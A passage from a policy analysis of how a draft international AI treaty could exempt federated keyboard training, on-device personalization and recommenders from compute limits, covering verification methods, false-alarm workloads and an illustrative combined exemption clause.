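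Because the stages are added up, a developer can't stay under the threshold by stopping a run and starting again. This method causes little trouble for ordinary products in California because the threshold is high and the law covers only foundation models, which are built for a wide range of tasks. It would cause a lot of trouble under the MIRI draft, where pre-training a phone's language model could exceed the Monitored Threshold by itself. A treaty that adopted California's method but exempted small additions would also have to forbid developers from dividing a large addition into many small ones.

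## Can an exemption be checked without inspecting phones?

Inspectors could check most of an exemption for federated learning without inspecting phones, because every phone's update passes through the company's aggregation server. Personalization that stays on one phone sends nothing to a server for inspectors to check, but it is also less of a concern. Recommenders may be the hardest products to check, even though they run in data centers that inspectors can enter.

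No government is likely to let foreign inspectors search its citizens' phones. Searches would expose the messages and notes that federated learning is meant to keep private, and inspectors could not search a billion phones. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer chips out of their review of enforcement methods. Any check has to rely on what companies hold, what they publish, and what an app visibly does.

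### What the aggregation server reveals

According to Zhang and colleagues, the server that averages the phones' changes in Gboard's original training is part of a service that Google uses for many products and that a team separate from Gboard runs. An inspector with access to that service could learn a lot in one place. The figures below assume a training run of typical length for a keyboard model with 10 million weights, stored at 4 bytes each.

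| What to check | Expected figure | What a mismatch would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the model sent to phones | 40 MB | A larger model than the company declared |
| Number of rounds | 3,000 | A run that continued past its declared end |
| Devices per round | 6,500 | More computing power than the company declared |
| Data received per round | Up to 260 GB | Larger updates, or more of them |
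| Destination of the merged weights | Testing, then users' phones | Reuse in another training run |

The amount of data is the weakest of these checks. A model with 3 billion weights would normally produce 12 GB of data per phone, but compression as strong as Covenant-72B's would shrink that to about 80 MB, only twice what the keyboard produces uncompressed. The size of the model that phones download is harder to disguise, since a phone needs the weights to train them.

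The server also can't measure how much arithmetic each phone did. If 6,500 phones trained without a break for 15 minutes in each of 3,000 rounds, at the speed Geyko and colleagues measured on an iPhone, they would perform 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP. That is above the Monitored Threshold and thousands of times more than a keyboard model needs. To rule this out, an inspector would have to read the instructions the server sends to phones, which can cap the amount of text each phone processes. The inspector could read them on the server and compare them with what arrives on a few phones bought in a shop. Google has published the code that runs on the phone.

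An undeclared aggregation server would be hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Google's newer system has trained keyboard models on as few as 14 machines. But an app that takes part in federated learning has to contact its server regularly, and security researchers can watch that traffic on their own phones.

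### Models that never leave the phone

If a phone trains a model for its owner and never sends the result anywhere, no company server has a record of it. An inspector could examine the app's code but couldn't see how often each owner used the app.

Inspectors could leave the training on phones alone and look for servers that collect the weights. One phone would need about 200 years to reach the Monitored Threshold, and a billion phones add up to a prohibited run only if somebody merges their models, which requires uploads to a server.

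That search would be difficult because an adapter's upload would not stand out in a phone's traffic. An adapter with 5 million weights takes up about 10 MB, no more than a few photos. A large cloud company could easily store a billion of them, about 10 petabytes. Ordinary backups would also copy adapters to company servers. A rule that treated any central collection as merging would include those backups, unless the phone encrypted them with a key that only its owner held. Inspectors could check for that encryption in the app's code.

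### Secure aggregation

To show the server only the total of the phones' updates, a simple version of secure aggregation has every pair of phones agree on a secret random number. One of the two adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. Suppose that phones A, B and C want to change a weight by +0.10, −0.02 and +0.04, and that their secret numbers are 5 for A and B, 2 for A and C, and 3 for B and C:

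A sends 0.10 + 5 + 2 = 7.10

B sends −0.02 − 5 + 3 = −2.02

C sends 0.04 − 2 − 3 = −4.96

The server learns nothing about any one phone from the numbers it receives, but they add up to 0.12, the same total as the real changes. The server divides by three and gets the correct average, +0.04.

Real systems must also handle phones that disconnect halfway, and older systems required phones to stay online through several exchanges. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a newer Google method in which a phone sends a single message. Small committees of phones hold the hints that unlock only the total. Google is using the method for statistics about an Android safety service.

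An inspector could still check the model's size, the number of rounds, the number of devices and the destination of the weights. But the inspector could not examine a single contribution, so a cheat could have a data center pose as a phone. Google's system already requests a token from each device to show that it is genuine, as a defense against networks of fake devices. The tokens carry no device identifier, and the training service neither stores nor logs them, so an inspector could not audit them afterwards. Google would have to keep a running count of valid tokens for each round.

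A company that controls the server could cheat more easily by adding updates computed in a data center to the average after the phones have sent theirs. Counting phones would not reveal this, so the inspector also needs to know which program the server runs.

### Differential privacy

When Google trained its earlier English model, it added random noise for differential privacy that was about seven times as large as the biggest change any one phone could make. The noise hid individual contributions but preserved the patterns that thousands of phones shared. It would not hinder an inspector who only needs to know how big a model is.

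The noise does interfere with one proposed method for verifying training. Ansari describes protocols in which a developer saves copies of the weights during a run, and a verifier later repeats part of the run to see whether the result matches. With the original form of federated learning, the verifier doesn't have the data needed to repeat the run because the text is still on the phones.

Google's newer system does hold the data, in encrypted form, but repeating a round with fresh noise would weaken its privacy. If three repeats gave an average change of 0.0431, 0.0378 and 0.0391 for the same weight, their mean would be 0.0400, which is likely to be closer to the true value than any given one of them. Averaging enough repeats would cancel the noise. Daly and colleagues therefore built the system to prevent such repeats. In their example, a program releases a model every ten rounds and crashes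 during round 206. It can restart from the end of round 200 or later, but not from an earlier round, because that would release the same rounds twice.

A program could in principle repeat a training round inside the protected machine and release only whether the results matched. Google would have to approve that program before any phone uploaded its data, since each upload is tied to a fixed list of programs. The check would also have to finish before the decryption keys expire, because after that nobody, including inspectors, can read the data. If the keys last 30 days and Google spends six collecting data, 24 days are left for training and checking.

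### How a server can prove what it ran

Confidential computing uses processors that can report which software they are running. When a protected machine starts, the processor calculates a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. It signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, producing a report called an attestation. Anyone with the source code can build the program, calculate its hash and compare it with the one in the attestation.

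*Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's design. Google has since used it in production, on AMD and Intel hardware, to compile statistics from phones (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025, *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*). Daly and colleagues extended it to training. For each training job, Google writes an access policy that contains the full text of the training program and the fingerprints of the software that will run it. Google publishes the policy in a public log run by an independent nonprofit, and nobody can delete an entry unnoticed. A phone uploads its data only after checking that the policy and the key service's software are both in the log.

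Meta has built something similar for collecting statistics. According to *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024), Meta publishes the server's code and its fingerprint, and each phone checks that the running program matches the fingerprint before sending anything.

A treaty authority could use the log to list every program that might ever process the phones' data, and could read the code, without inspecting a phone or visiting a data center. But Google designed the log to prove privacy, and a treaty needs proof of other things. Programs can load settings and other information when they start, and these never appear in the log. An auditor can confirm from the code that no such setting would break the privacy guarantee, but may not be able to tell how many weights the model has or which model the training started from. This looks fixable, because in an example that Daly and colleagues give,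 the program's text includes a maximum privacy loss, and Google could include a maximum model size and number of rounds in the same way.

An attestation also covers only what the protected machines do. Once the finished model leaves them, Google can copy it and train it further on other machines, and the log would not record that.

### Would a rival state believe it?

Attestation gives phone owners good evidence about a company they partly trust, but it is much weaker evidence between governments. Eichner and colleagues exclude physical attacks on the hardware from the scope of their design because such attacks take great skill and have no known remedy. They also exclude flaws in the processors themselves. Under a treaty, the suspect owns the machines, may have an intelligence agency's help, and has years to attack them.

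Protected hardware is also vulnerable to attack. Ansari lists successful attacks on Intel's earlier protected mode, and Gascón and Raykova expect researchers to keep finding new weaknesses. Their answer is to combine protected hardware with secure aggregation, so that people's data stay hidden even if the hardware fails. This would help the phone's owner, but the inspector would still lose the evidence of which program ran.

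Checking also depends on trusting whoever signs the reports. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* states that outsiders could discover any tampering, provided that the protections in processors from AMD, Intel and others work correctly. Beijing would have to trust American chip companies never to help Washington forge a report, and Washington would have the same concern about Chinese chips.

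Ansari concludes that attestation that can withstand attacks by a state still needs research and development. The paper suggests a more modest standard from nuclear inspections, in which tampering leaves traces that inspectors are likely to find. On-site inspection is already possible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes security cameras to show whether anyone has interfered with chips or monitoring equipment, and checks of a building's design to rule out hidden rooms. Cameras pointed at 14 machines would partly address the physical attacks that Google's design doesn't cover.

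Phones could add another safeguard. The design allows a phone to require more than one signature on a program, for example from an independent auditor, although Google's production system did not use this option when Eichner and colleagues described it. If the Coalition Technical Body were the second signer, phones would send data only to programs it had approved, and inspectors would not need to examine phones. Governments might well refuse to give a foreign body a veto over a domestic keyboard app.

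For a keyboard model, attestation, cameras and occasional visits are probably enough, since a company would gain little by cheating with a model of 10 million weights. It would gain more by cheating with a larger model. A Google team wrote in *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) that it expects confidential computing to make federated training possible for large language models, and a rival state would want much better proof for models of that size.

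### Recommenders in the data center

A recommender's weights are on the company's own servers, so inspectors would not need access to phones. Large companies usually train on one cluster of machines and answer users' requests on another (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*). A parameter server between the two stores the current weights and passes on the changes. Inspectors could check what kind of model it holds and where it sends the weights, much as they would with an aggregation server.

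The video app Kuaishou has reported a recommendation model with more than 100 trillion weights, which take up over 200 terabytes. In a system at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, more than 10 percent of the embedding tables changed within ten minutes. If a tenth of a 200-terabyte model changed that quickly, sending the changes over a 100-gigabit-per-second link would take more than 26 minutes. An inspector could not follow every change, but could confirm that nearly all the weights are embeddings, which is very unusual for a language model.

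The separation between clusters that train models and clusters that answer requests may not last. Yu and colleagues built a system that trains small adapters on the machines that answer requests, so the weights don't have to move between clusters. The training runs on those machines' CPUs, which at ByteDance were never more than about 20 percent busy. Sensors attached to AI chips would not detect it.

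Inspectors can't ignore these facilities, because a blanket exemption would leave a very large place to hide a training run. Recommenders use more than half of Meta's training compute, according to figures that Yu and colleagues cite.

Recent experiments show that outsiders can often tell training from inference by measuring a chip's power draw. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200 data-center chip and recorded 17 language models and 25 other computing workloads. Software classified the work correctly 97 percent of the time from five seconds of the signal, even for models it had not encountered before. Training is recognizable mainly by a dip in power when the chip updates the weights, a step that depends more on memory than arithmetic. When the researchers hid small adapter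 updates among inference, detection fell to between 48 and 88 percent, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the dip raised it to at least 98 percent.

A recommender's operator already admits to training, so inspectors need to know whether the chips are training a recommender or a language model. That experiment didn't test this distinction, because every AI model in it was a language model. Other signals don't help much. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that traffic within a server looks similar in training and inference, and that a state could break one large job into many that look harmless.

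The method in Kimpson (2026), *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, seems better suited to the problem. It starts with recordings of a GPU's supply current during declared work alone, then flags anything that looks different. In a day-long test, it caught all 188 hidden episodes of training, typically within three seconds, without having learned what training looks like. Inspectors could record a recommender's normal signal in the same way.

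But the declared work in that test was inference and idling. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples of permitted work used to set the alarm level, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. A recommender's normal signal contains a lot of training. Neither experiment included a recommender, so it is unknown whether that signal differs enough from a language model's for such a monitor to work.

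### How many runs would inspectors have to read?

False alarms could overwhelm inspectors even if the sensors worked. In April 2026, Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Kimpson's monitor has since raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip. One alarm is not enough to establish a rate, but at that frequency, 1,000 chips running around the clock would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day.

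Declarations would add to the verification workload. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of 32 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2026, including 17 above 10^26 and 2 above 10^27. That is 15 models between 10^25 and 10^26 and another 15 between 10^26 and 10^27, and the forecast's method implies similar numbers in each lower tenfold range. Extending the pattern gives 47 new models above 10^24, 62 above 10^23 and 77 above 10^22.

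The lower figures are certainly far too small, because the underlying database includes only notable models. By MIRI's estimate of a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP, a run of 10^22 costs around $10,000, which many universities and small companies can afford. The rough upper figure assumes that 1 percent of the 20.2 million leading AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite spent the whole year on runs just at the threshold, each chip working at 30 percent of an H100's peak speed. The table also shows how often the operator of the recommender in the earlier example, which runs on 1,000 H100s, would file a declaration if one were required each time the system used another threshold's worth of computation.

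| Threshold | New notable models in 2026 | One recommender, per year | Runs by 1% of the world's AI chips, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 77 | 936 | 190,000 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 62 | 94 | 19,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 47 | 9 | 1,900 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 32 | 0 or 1 | 190 |

Keyboard models, and personal models if each is counted separately, would add no declarations at any of these thresholds. With no threshold, a billion phones that each trained once a month would require 12 billion declarations a year.

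If inspectors wrongly suspect 1 percent of harmless runs and need a week to clear each one, there would be 1,900 false alarms at the upper figure for 10^22 FLOP, enough to occupy about 40 inspectors full time. At 10^24 FLOP, there would be 19. The lower threshold catches more hidden runs, but inspectors also have to pick them out from more harmless ones.

Much of the paperwork would come from products that nobody suspects. At a threshold of 10^22, the operator of one recommender would file 936 declarations a year, 12 times as many as all of that year's notable models combined would require. The operator could instead declare the whole system once a year, but inspectors would then need a way to know that it remained only a recommender between their visits.

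## What could a workable exemption say?

A workable exemption would need several conditions, because any single one would either leave ordinary products restricted or let a prohibited run through. A compute threshold can miss a run that a developer has split up or merged from small pieces, and a size floor exempts little beyond keyboard software. The MIRI draft contains two other ideas, a carveout by purpose and a list of approved techniques, but neither would work as an exemption by itself.

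### Exempting training by its purpose

Article IV(4) of the draft lets the Coalition Technical Body grant carveouts for activities that its director-general considers safe, such as medical technology. A carveout can permit a training run above the Strict Threshold if the body oversees the run. For runs between the Monitored and Strict Thresholds, a carveout can create a presumption of approval, so a developer would still report the run but could expect permission.

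The best reason to exempt a recommender is its purpose, since a compute count can't distinguish it from a language model. But the paragraph gives no criteria for "safe" and sets no upper limit on computation. A carveout for medical technology would cover a model that finds tumors in X-rays. It could also cover a large language model that a company trains to answer doctors' questions, and that model would probably answer other people's questions too.

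Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose slowing AI development by limiting the share of a company's chips that works on making AI more capable. Each company would log and classify every job, and an outside auditor would check the result. They concede that such work is hard to define precisely and that there are many edge cases. For each customer request, the log would also record whether the text later feeds into training, even if the company paraphrases it first, which would help with products like Cursor's.

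Dean and Larsen think tougher auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried to cheat. That may be good enough for slowing a whole company, but it is much too coarse for finding one run. For a company running 100,000 H100s for a year at 30 percent of peak speed, an error of 6 percent of all computation would be 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 56 times the Strict Threshold.

### A list of approved techniques

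Under Article IV(5), the Coalition Technical Body keeps an AI Technique Whitelist, and training runs above the Monitored Threshold may use only the methods on it. MIRI explains that developers could keep using algorithms from before the agreement. A newer algorithm in a monitored run would suggest that someone had done restricted research.

A list of approved methods makes sense as a check on large runs, but it would be a poor basis for an exemption. Keyboards, phone adapters and volunteer projects all rely on published methods such as gradient descent, averaging and low-rank adaptation. If using approved methods made a run exempt, a developer could train a model of any size with the algorithms of 2025. A shorter list wouldn't help much, because the averaging used to improve keyboards was also used to train Covenant-72B.

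The list could also delay harmless products. An engineer who found a better way to average keyboard updates would lose the exemption until the authority approved the new method. The draft avoids this by applying the list only above 10^22 FLOP.

### An illustrative combined clause

The following clause is an illustration and does not appear in any draft treaty. Its compute figures come from the MIRI draft, and its size floor of 100 million weights is the upper end of the 50 to 100 million range suggested above.

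1. Training is exempt if it meets all three of these conditions:
   - **Compute:** The training added to the model totals less than 10^22 FLOP. The count starts from the latest version that the Coalition Technical Body approved or that existed when the treaty took effect. If there is no such version, all the model's training counts.
   - **Reach:** The whole model has fewer than 100 million weights, or it can perform only a narrow set of tasks, or the updated copy serves one person or organization for its own use.
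   - **No merging:** Nobody combines the updated weights into a general-purpose model that serves other people.
2. One operator's exempt training, including that of companies under the same control, may not exceed 10^23 FLOP a year. Training on users' own devices doesn't count while the results stay there.
3. Nobody may divide training among companies, places or periods in order to meet these conditions. Divided training counts as one run.
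4. Phones and other consumer devices do not become a covered chip cluster by taking part in exempt training.
5. The Coalition Technical Body reviews the numbers every year, and the United States and China must agree to any change. If they can't agree, the compute limit falls to a third of its previous level for general-purpose models and stays the same for small and narrow ones.

The compute limit contains the damage if another condition turns out to be wrong, for example if models with 90 million weights become more capable than expected. Because the count starts at an approved version, pre-training a phone's language model doesn't use up its owner's allowance. Developers also can't reset the count by pausing a run, because only approval resets it.

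Each of the three ways to meet the reach condition has its own justification. A small model can learn only so much. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) cites research that found a critical size below which a model can't learn rare and complex tasks even with unlimited data, because common tasks use up its capacity. This supports a size floor, though it doesn't establish that 100 million is the right number. A narrow model, such as one that only transcribes speech, may need a billion weights and still be unable to do anything else. A copy that serves one person or organization doesn't pool what many people have taught it. The words "for its own use" stop a developer from naming itself as the single user and then selling the model.

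The ban on merging is necessary because a billion phones can each train legally and still produce updates that could be merged into a prohibited model. The yearly cap limits how much training an operator could disguise as personalization on its own servers. The cap is 10^23 FLOP, the same as the draft's limit for post-training, so an operator that secretly put a full year's exempt training into one model would only just reach that limit.

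Article IV of the MIRI draft has no rule against splitting training runs, so the exemption adds one. Article V already has similar rules for chips. It forbids countries to break up or reassign sets of chips so that they no longer count as a covered cluster, or to move unmonitored chips between sites to defeat monitoring. The exemption also includes a paragraph on devices because most of the keyboard's problems under the draft come from the chip rules, not the training rules.

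### Eight cases

To compare the designs, suppose that a treaty covers every weight update, that each design in turn is the only exemption, and that any training outside the exemption needs a report and approval. The eight cases rest on these assumptions:

| Case | Weights | Training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Federated keyboard | 6.4 million | 8 × 10^17 FLOP in total |
| Private adapter on a phone | A few million, on a model with 3 billion | 1.8 × 10^15 a month per phone |
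| National recommender | 64 billion, mostly embeddings | 9 × 10^24 a year |
| Hospital fine-tuning an open model | 8 billion | 1.4 × 10^19 in total |
| Coding tool retrained from user traffic | 1 trillion, of which 32 billion active | 3.4 × 10^23 a year |
| Volunteers training a general model over the internet | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 in total |
| Nightly merging of all users' adapters into a general assistant | 3 billion | 6 × 10^22 a night |
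| One run split among 120 subsidiaries | 70 billion | 9 × 10^21 each, 1.1 × 10^24 in total |

The keyboard, phone and recommender figures come from the earlier examples, and the volunteers' run is the size of Covenant-72B. The merging case uses the earlier example of a billion phones, with the month's training spread over 30 nights.

The hospital trains three times on 100,000 patient letters of 1,000 tokens each:

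6 × (8 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP

The coding tool learns from 1 billion tokens in each five-hour cycle, or about 1,750 cycles a year:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × 10^9 ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP per cycle

These are round numbers for an imaginary product, not estimates for Cursor.

The results table uses a compute threshold of 10^22 FLOP per run and a floor of 100 million weights, counting all the weights in the model. The results for the purpose carveout assume that the authority has approved keyboards, personalization, recommendations and medical technology. "Covered" means that the operator needs approval.

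| Case | Compute threshold | Size floor | Purpose carveout | Technique list | Combined clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated keyboard | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Private phone adapter | Exempt | Covered | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| National recommender | Covered | Covered | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |
| Hospital | Exempt | Covered | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Coding tool | Covered after 11 days | Covered | Unclear | Exempt | Covered |
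| Volunteers | Covered | Covered | Covered | Exempt | Covered |
| Nightly merging | Covered only if the phones' training counts | Covered | Unclear | Exempt | Covered |
| Split run | Covered only if the pieces count together | Covered | Covered, unless the subsidiaries lie | Exempt | Covered |

### Where the designs disagree

The size floor is the only design that doesn't exempt the phone adapter and the hospital, because it counts the large model under the adapter. Counting only the adapter would exempt both, but it would also exempt the nightly merge. The merged adapter combines training from a billion people's phones but is no bigger than one person's adapter, so a size floor can't distinguish the two.

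The recommender is the hardest case for the combined clause. It is narrow, so it meets the reach condition, but it exceeds the compute limit after nine hours. Raising the limit for narrow models would solve this, but it would also let a company run 1,000 chips on training that nobody had approved. It seems better to leave the recommender to a carveout with oversight, as the MIRI draft would. Its operator has 62 times as many chips as the draft allows outside monitored facilities, so inspectors will be there anyway. Approval would mean a yearly declaration and tests to confirm that the system still only recommends things.

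Under the compute threshold alone, the coding tool needs approval only after 11 days, although the product has not changed. The threshold also treats all training as equally productive. Epoch AI points out that the same amount of computation yields different amounts of capability at different stages of training, with reasoning training as the main example. A purpose carveout gives no clear result, because the same updates adapt a product and improve a general model. The combined clause covers the tool from the first update, because the model is large, can do many things and serves everyone who pays for it.

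When volunteers train a model together, it may be unclear who has to apply for approval. Article IV requires each country to report the runs of anyone in its jurisdiction. If contributors to one run live in ten countries, the authority might get ten reports, or none if each government leaves it to the others. A treaty could assign responsibility to whoever admits the participants or publishes the merged weights. If nobody does either, each contributor would have to be responsible for the whole run.

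Nightly merging is legal under a plain threshold if the treaty counts only the merge, because averaging takes little arithmetic. Under the combined clause, the phones' training also counts once the company merges the adapters. The first night's 6 × 10^22 FLOP is six times the limit, and the total would pass the Strict Threshold on the 17th night.

In the split run, every subsidiary stays 10 percent below the threshold. A rule that combines the training done by companies under common ownership would catch this, but a developer could hire 120 unrelated companies instead. The rule against splitting would cover them too, as long as inspectors could show that the pieces belonged to one model.

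### Is a simple threshold enough?

If a treaty counts all the training that ends in the same weights, a threshold of 10^22 FLOP alone gives almost the same results as the combined clause. Across the eight cases, the results differ only for the coding tool's first 11 days. Drafters who expect a treaty to last only a few years could reasonably use the threshold alone, provided they also changed the chip rules so that phones working together did not count as a cluster.

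A plain threshold also leaves less to argue about. Scher and colleagues note that treaties often use numerical caps because they prevent disputes about the meaning of words, citing the 1974 treaty that limited US and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

Heim and Koessler would simplify the count further by including only the large pre-training run. They accept that fine-tuning can add a lot of capability, but they recommend this rule because it fits the known relationship between compute and performance and avoids impractical repeated measurements. The rule suits a law that picks out models for closer review. In a treaty like MIRI's, it would exempt the hospital and the phones, but also the coding tool and the nightly merge.

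The case for more conditions gets stronger as the compute threshold falls. Ansari quotes a warning that "naively adjusting compute metering thresholds" to stop small dangerous models would disrupt many harmless academic and business uses. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that under a lower threshold, inspectors could still monitor known facilities and track new chips, though at a higher cost, but finding hidden facilities would become intractable. This is a good reason not to use inspectors to check keyboard personalization.

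The combined clause would exempt some products for longer than others. If the limit for general-purpose models fell threefold every year, the hospital's training would exceed it after almost six years, and the phone adapter's after nearly ten. Only models that are both small and narrow would keep their exemption indefinitely. A hospital would eventually need a medical carveout, because by then 10^19 FLOP might be enough to make a general model dangerous.

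The clause would also be too strict if it replaced the draft's rule that runs below the Monitored Threshold are unrestricted. A student who trains a general model with 1 billion weights on 10 billion tokens uses only 6 × 10^19 FLOP, but would need approval to release the model because it is neither small nor narrow and would serve other people. It would be better to keep that rule and add the clause to it. The rules on merging and splitting would then have to apply below the threshold too, or a developer could avoid the clause by splitting a large run into parts that each fall below it.

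### Are weight updates the wrong test?

Some critics think that arguing over which weight updates to exempt misses the larger problem, because a model can improve without weight updates. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a rapid increase in the computation models use when answering could derail governance based on training thresholds. *The Inference Gap* (2026) argues more specifically that a developer could train a model below a threshold, then use enough computation when running it to match frontier systems without facing the stricter rules.

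The data so far suggest that training still matters a lot. Ruiloba Portilla compared models' test scores with the computation used to train them and the number of tokens they used to answer. Using more tokens raised scores by less and less until they plateaued. On a test of graduate-level science, models needed about 14 times as many tokens to match the score of models trained with ten times as much computation. Models with more training also scored higher at every token budget.

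The benefit of longer reasoning also varied with model size. On a test of scientific programming, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gained about five times as much from each extra token as the smaller gpt-oss-20b, although the smaller model gained more on another test. A small exempt model would probably gain less from long reasoning on hard problems, which gives drafters another reason to include size among the conditions.

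The evidence is less reassuring about models that write training data for other models. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a common set of tests has been falling about 73-fold a year, so a developer could cheaply use a strong existing model to write good training text for a small one. The compute limit in the combined clause should therefore include the computation used to write that text, as the European Commission's rules already do.

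If these critics are right, a treaty needs rules on inference as well as training. Their argument gives drafters no reason to cover keyboards, because a broader test wouldn't make keyboard models any more dangerous. But it weakens the case for a long, complicated exemption, since negotiators may do more good by working on the gap in the main rule.

### Objections to the combined clause

Any exemption gives evaders something to exploit. A treaty without exemptions would be easier to explain, and requiring approval for all training would give the authority useful information. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to study models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, partly to learn whether algorithms are improving in spite of the research ban. Inspectors would get no such warning from exempt training. But they would learn little about frontier methods from a keyboard model with 6.4 million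 weights, and requiring every phone to report would produce billions of reports that nobody could check. Arms control has accepted this kind of limit before, as when the 1963 test ban, which Scher and colleagues mention, left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect.

**Companies can lie about purpose.** The clause relies on stated purpose as little as possible. Inspectors would decide whether a model is narrow by testing what it can do, and its size, its computation and the number of people it serves are facts that a company's records and servers can show. Operators could still disguise a run as thousands of private customer jobs. Dean and Larsen suggest that every two weeks a company should describe perhaps 30 of its non-capabilities projects, drawn at random in proportion to their computation. If 1 percent of the exempt computation belonged to a hidden run, the chance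 that one such sample included it would be:

1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 26 percent

Over a month, with two samples, the chance of detection rises to about 45 percent, and over a year it exceeds 99.9 percent, so random checks would work better against a long run than a short one. These figures assume that an auditor who looks at a piece of the hidden run recognizes it, which a careful cheat would try to prevent.

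**Complicated rules lead to disputes.** Lawyers could argue for years about what counts as a narrow task, an operator or a merger. The stakes would be high because the MIRI draft presumes that unauthorized training above its limits aims at superintelligence. Drafters can reduce the problem by applying the numerical limits first. In the eight cases, nobody has to decide what "narrow" means: the keyboard qualifies by size, the phone and the hospital qualify because each copy has one user, and the other five exceed a compute limit. The word matters only for mid-sized products such as speech recognition, so drafters who distrust it could delete it and require those products to apply for a carveout. A treaty could also let companies ask for a ruling in advance. An honest mistake would then lead to a pause and a recount, without the presumption that the company was trying to build superintelligence.

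**A cap penalizes the largest honest companies.** The provider in the earlier example, with 10,000 fine-tuning customers, would use 6 × 10^22 FLOP a year, which is under the cap. With 20,000 customers it would exceed the cap, even though it did the same training for each one. Customers might then move to smaller providers, which would spread training over more companies and make it harder to monitor.

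The burden is smaller than it looks. About 11 H100s running at 30 percent of peak speed can perform 10^23 FLOP in a year, so an operator that reaches the cap on its own chips probably has nearly enough to require a monitored facility. The authority could also use the presumption of approval in Article IV(4) to approve a class of customer jobs at once. Large companies would still do more paperwork than small ones, which seems fair because they could hide a training run most easily.

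**The authority could be captured or deadlocked.** The United States and China appoint the director-general, can recall that person and fund the budget. Either government might push for a generous reading of "narrow" to help its own companies. The companies would also apply pressure. Barnett expects AI developers to lobby against restraint as they now lobby against regulation, and cites a case in which one apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit critics. Publishing each exemption decision with its reasons would make favoritism easier to notice. As a further safeguard, the treaty could let the director-general tighten a limit alone in an emergency but never loosen one.

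Deadlock is harder to fix. If the United States and China disagree about a change, the old limit stays in force and becomes less strict as algorithms improve. The automatic reduction in the illustrative clause would prevent this, but it would also let a government that wanted a lower limit get one by refusing to agree to anything else. Its rival would have to accept the reduction or offer something in exchange for agreement. Drafters have to choose which risk to accept, and for a treaty meant to stop superintelligence, a limit that becomes too strict is easier to correct than one that becomes too loose.
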